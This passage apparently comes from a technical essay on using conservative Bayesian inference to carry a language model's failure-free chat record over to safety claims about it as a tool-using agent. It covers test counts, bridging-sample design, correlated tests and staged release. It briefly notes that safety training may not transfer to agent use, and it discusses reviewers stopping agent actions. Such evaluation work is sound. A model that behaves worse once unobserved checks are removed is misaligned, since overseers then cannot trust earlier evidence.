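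Suppose an assessor has confidence $\theta$, before testing, that an agent's failure rate $X$ is no higher than a goal $\varepsilon$. The assessor wants to claim that $X$ is no higher than a looser bound $p$. The least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. A good agent is then as mediocre as the beliefs allow and a bad one is only just too dangerous, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. After $n$ tests without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives

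$$P(X \le p \mid n) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

With a goal of 10 per 100,000, a bound of 100 and $\theta = 0.8$, the confidence reaches 95% after about 1,730 failure-free tests. It takes 830 tests at $\theta = 0.9$ and 3,270 at $\theta = 0.5$. This confidence is a probability about the agent's failure rate, whereas the 3,000 tests from the rule of three limit how often an unsafe agent would pass. If the goal were 66.5 per 100,000, the reweighted chat rate, the assessor would need about 4,650 tests at $\theta = 0.8$, because failure-free tests hardly distinguish a rate of 66.5 from one of 100.

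The saving therefore comes from $\theta$, which needs its own support. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests starting from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that turned out to be sound. Past confidence has sometimes been badly wrong. For example, the early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*).

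The method also requires much more testing than classical statistics after a failure. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, supporting a claim about road deaths after a single fatality requires 243 million miles by classical statistics and 3.88 billion by this method, even with $\theta = 0.9$. Under the least favourable prior in this case, a good vehicle is almost perfect, so even one death is strong evidence that the vehicle is not good.

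An analyst also has to recalculate the least favourable prior for each kind of claim. The prior for a bound on the failure rate differs from the one for the average rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other produces optimistic answers. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds another set of priors for the chance of surviving a given number of future demands.

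### A vehicle that moves from winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to an automated vehicle that has driven a city in winter and will now drive it in summer. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be its failure rates per driving scenario in the old and new conditions. The assessor holds three beliefs:

$$P(X_A \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(X_B \le \varepsilon) = \theta, \qquad P(X_B \le X_A) = \varphi.$$

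The last is the belief that the new setting is no worse than the existing one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) had used this belief in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Here it rests on exposure to adverse scenarios, which make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving.

The example sets $\varepsilon$ at 10 per 100,000, the claimed bound at 100 per 100,000, $\theta$ at 0.8 and $\varphi$ at 0.9. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios to 200 failure-free summer ones raises confidence in the summer claim from 0.844 to about 0.899. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and that further winter evidence adds less and less.

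They omit the proof and cite earlier work for a similar one. For the same beliefs, the formulas in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) give lower figures, about 0.83 without winter evidence and 0.85 with it. Under those formulas, the winter scenarios would replace about 160 summer ones, so the rate at which winter scenarios replace summer ones is similar.

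The benefit levels off because the old evidence can rule out only some of the bad possibilities. A long safe winter makes it unlikely that the vehicle is dangerous in both seasons, but it doesn't reduce the 10% probability that summer is worse. In the worst case, that entire 10% is the probability that the vehicle is perfect in winter and slightly too dangerous in summer. Under the 2021 formula, confidence peaks at about 0.86 with 2,200 winter scenarios, then falls to about 0.76 with 10,000. The 2026 example doesn't show this fall because it stops at 1,000.

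### When a safe record weakens the claim

Zhao and colleagues had already found this decline in their analysis of two cities. A vehicle has driven in City A without a death, and its maker wants 95% confidence that it will cause no more deaths per mile in City B than human drivers do. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers in City A, but has no such belief about City B. For the same claim about City A alone, 69 million miles without a death would be sufficient support.

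After those 69 million miles in City A, the mileage still needed in City B depends heavily on $\varphi$, the confidence that B is no worse than A. If $\varphi = 1$, City B needs no driving at all. At $\varphi = 0.99$ it needs about 19 million miles, and at $\varphi = 0.8$ about 170 million, more than twice what City A needed from scratch. City B can need more miles than City A did because the assessor had a strong belief about City A but has only a weaker, indirect one about City B.

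More driving in City A lowers the requirement at first. By their formula, the requirement at $\varphi = 0.8$ falls to about 160 million miles once the vehicle has driven roughly 360 million in A, then rises again to about 260 million after 10 billion miles in A. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" stage. The requirement rises because such a spotless record suggests the vehicle is even safer than the goal, and under the worst-case prior, a vehicle that is nearly perfect in A is always dangerous in B.

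An assessor who finds this absurd must also believe something that links the two cities, and could add that belief as a constraint. But the effect may be realistic for language models, because an exceptionally clean chat record may partly reflect safety training that doesn't carry over to agent use, as in Anthropic's experiment.

### Whether agent use is no worse than chat

Salako and colleagues describe six situations that support a no-worse claim, including repairing known defects, adding an independent safety monitor, and moving a system from a deliberately stressful test environment to an easier one. Moving from chat to agents reverses the last two, because the agent gets more of the tasks that fail often and no longer has a person deciding whether to act on its proposals.

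Reweighting can correct for harder tasks, but not for the effects of tools, long sessions and missing human checks. An analyst who saw no reason to expect a change in either direction would set $\varphi$ at 0.5. A higher value seems hard to defend without direct evidence, and anyone who expects tools to do harm should set it lower.

Suppose we combine such values with 1,000 failure-free chat tasks, sampled to match the agent's mix of tasks, and an 80% prior belief that the chat failure rate is at most 10 per 100,000. The two-city formula then gives the number of failure-free agent tests needed for 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below 100 per 100,000.

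| Confidence that agents are no worse ($\varphi$) | Failure-free agent tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 730 |
| 0.99 | 890 |
| 0.9 | 1,830 |
| 0.8 | 2,510 |
| 0.5 | 4,100 |
| 0.3 | 5,650 |
| 0.2 or less | No number is enough |

The chat evidence improves on the plain 3,000 tests only if $\varphi$ is above about 0.7. If $\varphi$ is $1-\theta$ (here 0.2) or lower, the stated beliefs are consistent with every agent being unsafe, whatever the test results.

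The chat record still doesn't help if the developer has a prior belief about the agent itself, again with $\theta = 0.8$. Salako and colleagues show that when $\varphi$ is between $1-\theta$ and $\theta$, the worst case no longer depends on $\varphi$, and by their formula more chat evidence only lowers the result. After 1,000 failure-free chats, the developer would need about 2,160 agent tests, compared with 1,730 for someone who held the same belief about the agent and ignored chat.

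A large chat record increases the number of agent tests needed if the goal is too loose for a record of that size. With a million failure-free chats and a goal of 10 per 100,000, the two-city formula requires over 100,000 agent tests for every $\varphi$ below 1 in the table for which it gives an answer. A goal of 0.1 per 100,000 would reduce this to about 2,000 at $\varphi = 0.9$, but the developer must have been 80% confident of meeting that stricter goal before looking at the chats.

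### How much worse the agent could be

"No worse" is a demanding belief, and a developer may find it easier to defend a limit on how much worse the agent is. Return to the invented example, in which a fifth of the agent's tasks have no chat counterpart. Let $m$ be the factor by which tool access multiplies the carried-over rates on the other four fifths, and let $r$ again be the failure rate in the new fifth. The earlier formula for the overall rate becomes

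$$R_T = 53.2\,m + 0.2\,r,$$

in failures per 100,000 tasks. If the tolerated rate is 100, the claim fails whenever $m$ exceeds 1.88, even if the new fifth never fails. With no multiplication, the new fifth must stay below 234 per 100,000, as before, and showing that takes about 1,282 failure-free tests.

| Multiplier on carried-over rates | Highest tolerable rate in the new fifth | Failure-free tests to show it |
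|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 1,282 |
| 1.25 | 168 | 1,791 |
| 1.5 | 101 | 2,970 |
| 1.75 | 35 | 8,696 |
| 1.88 or more | None | The claim fails |

If the multiplier is about 1.5, the developer might as well leave out the chat record and run 3,000 tests on the agent's full mix. Even if the multiplier is exactly 1, using the record reduces the number of tests by at most 57%.

These figures ignore sampling error in the chat estimate. The upper limit of its 95% interval is about 85 per 100,000, and at that rate the claim would fail at a multiplier of 1.47. With a multiplier of 1 and the same chat rate, the rate in the new fifth would have to be below 160 per 100,000, which would take 1,875 tests to show.

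The agent must also pass all 1,282 tests. If it fails on the new fifth of tasks at the same rate as on the others, 66.5 per 100,000, it has only a 43% chance of doing so. For an 80% chance of success, a developer would plan about 3,300 tests and allow up to three failures.

### Designing a bridging sample

A bridging sample has to include a matched-prompt experiment to measure the multiplier, but ordinary tasks fail too rarely for such an experiment. If the true multiplier is 1, researchers need about 31 failures in each mode for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 1.88. At 66.5 failures per 100,000 tasks, that takes about 47,000 tasks in each mode. If researchers choose harder tasks that fail 3% of the time, about 1,000 in each mode are enough, and failures are still rare enough that multiplying rates and multiplying odds give nearly the same answer. The developer then has to assume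 that the multiplier on hard tasks also holds for ordinary ones.

With only 1,000 tasks in each mode, a measured multiplier of exactly 1 would have an upper limit of about 1.5, which removes the saving in agent testing. With 4,100 tasks in each, the limit falls to about 1.23. After adding the sampling error in the chat rate, the four covered fifths might contribute up to 73 of the 100 failures allowed per 100,000 tasks. That leaves 27 for the new fifth, so its own failure rate must stay below about 135 per 100,000.

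Most of the direct tests should therefore go to the tasks that chat doesn't cover. If the true failure rate on those tasks is 66.5 per 100,000, about 13,500 tests would give an 80% chance of showing that it is below 135 per 100,000, allowing up to 11 failures.

| Part of the sample | Agent runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks, also run without tools | 4,100 | Limit the multiplier |
| Tasks with no chat counterpart | 13,500 | Limit the rate in the new fifth |
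| Ordinary tasks with a chat counterpart | 2,000 | Check for conflict with chat |

The total is 19,600 agent runs. A developer who ignored chat and wanted the same 80% chance of passing would need about 47,000 direct tests, because a true rate of 66.5 is hard to distinguish from the limit of 100. Using the chat record could therefore cut the testing by more than half here. That saving depends on the multiplier measured in the matched experiment being near 1. If it were above about 1.37, the claim would fail whatever the results in the new fifth. The design that uses chat is also slightly less strict, because separate 95% limits on the covered and uncovered tasks guarantee only 90% confidence in the sum.

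These counts assume independent tests. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from workplace agents, derives its cases from 76 source tasks. Because cases from the same task are related, it resamples whole source tasks to calculate its intervals. If a developer ran 1,280 tests as ten variants of each of 128 scenarios, and the variants of each scenario always had the same outcome, the tests would count as 128. The upper bound after no failures would then be about 2,300 per 100,000 instead of 234. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that further successes can eventually reduce confidence when the prior evidence is weak and tests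 may be correlated.

The developer should also record the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that failure counts that don't distinguish types can support over-optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The types for a vehicle's safety monitor are missed dangers and false alarms. An agent's log could separate proposed actions from completed ones and note which tool was involved.

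Salako and Muhammad also point out that a safe outcome after an intervention such as braking doesn't show that the intervention was necessary. Similarly, if a reviewer stops an agent's action, someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise, and the test plan should include the rule for that judgement.

#### A rule for dropping the chat evidence

A rule written before testing prevents a developer from explaining away direct test results that conflict with the chat record. For example, if the chat rates carry over, the 2,000 ordinary tasks in the table should produce about 1.3 failures. The developer could commit to dropping the chat evidence and judging the agent on direct tests alone if there are four or more.

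If the chat rates were right, this rule would still discard them about 5% of the time. It would detect a fivefold multiplier 90% of the time and a threefold one 57% of the time, but a multiplier of 1.88 only 24% of the time. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the chat rates hold, and the matched experiment is still needed to set the limit on the multiplier.

The same commitment should cover the prior beliefs. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to pick whichever formal version of the no-worse belief gives the most favourable result.

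#### Releasing in stages

Monitoring after release can supply more evidence than a developer could gather beforehand. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification this way. Test flights may justify flying a small fleet for six months, though they can't show that an aircraft model will fly safely for its whole life. Experience from those six months then justifies a larger fleet.

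Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast such an expansion can go. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system can't cause a certain accident, and assumes nothing about its failure rate if it can. After a period without that accident, the chance of avoiding it for a further period five times as long is at least 94%. If the assessor starts with 50% confidence and wants to be 95% confident of avoiding the accident, the next period can be only a fifth as long as the past one. After 3,000 agent tasks without a particular grave failure, the next stage could therefore be about 15,000 tasks with 90% initial confidence, or 600 with 50%.

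Growth in the number of users shortens this horizon in calendar time. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, five times the past amount of driving takes about 1.45 times the past number of months. Agent use can grow much faster, so the stages should have limits on the number of tasks as well as dates.

An update to the model also changes the system under test. Zhao and colleagues warn against extrapolating a falling rate of human takeovers in automated vehicles, because a single update can reverse the trend and supervisors may intervene less as they come to trust the system. The same problems could affect the rate at which users interrupt an agent.

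### Bridging studies for drugs

Drug regulators use bridging studies for a similar purpose. The international guideline ICH E5 (1998) covers drugs that companies have tested in one region and want to sell in another. Regulators first consider how sensitive the drug is likely to be to differences in genetics, diet and medical practice. They may then ask for a supplementary study in the new region, such as one comparing how patients respond to different doses. If patients respond similarly in both regions, regulators can accept the foreign trials as evidence. If they don't, the company may have to change the dose or run a larger trial.

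The matched experiment works the same way: it measures a common outcome in the new setting to justify carrying over a much larger record of earlier evidence. But tools change what a model can do, whereas a drug is the same molecule in both regions.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to Salako and colleagues. They consider this too strict, because a small change makes old evidence less relevant without making it worthless. Under the standard, chat use would not count as evidence for agent use, and giving a model tools is a bigger change than the small ones their argument covers.

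### Failures too rare for any sample

The worst failures may be far rarer than 100 per 100,000, and rarer failures take more tests to rule out. Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem for conventional software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. To show that an agent causes some catastrophe less than once in ten million tasks, the rule of three requires 30 million failure-free tests. Conservative Bayesian inference lowers this to about 7.5 million for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the rate is a hundred times lower than that limit, but a bridging sample has only a few thousand tasks.

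The objection seems right about testing alone. Even when we are confident that a failure rate is low, a small chance that it is high can account for most of the average. On a workshop slide, Strigini (2025) combined 90% confidence in a failure rate of one in ten million with a 10% chance that the rate is one in a hundred. The average is about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance of the higher rate.

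Testing reduces that kind of doubt quickly at first. After 1,000 failure-free tasks, the 10% contributes at most about 4 per 100,000 to the average, whatever bad rate it stands for. Before testing, it contributed 100 per 100,000. Reducing this to one in ten million would take about 390,000 failure-free tasks. A moderate sample can therefore expose an agent that is much worse than expected, and such an agent may be the most likely cause of a catastrophe soon after release.

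Regulators deal with the remaining gap differently. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities rely on evidence of good development practice and don't ask for statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. The UK's nuclear regulator also asks for independent checks, including statistical testing, but the systems involved are usually one of several layers of protection. An agent's developer could add such layers, for example by denying the agent write access to backups. That would make permanent data loss much less likely whatever the model does, and engineers can test an access control far more thoroughly than the model.
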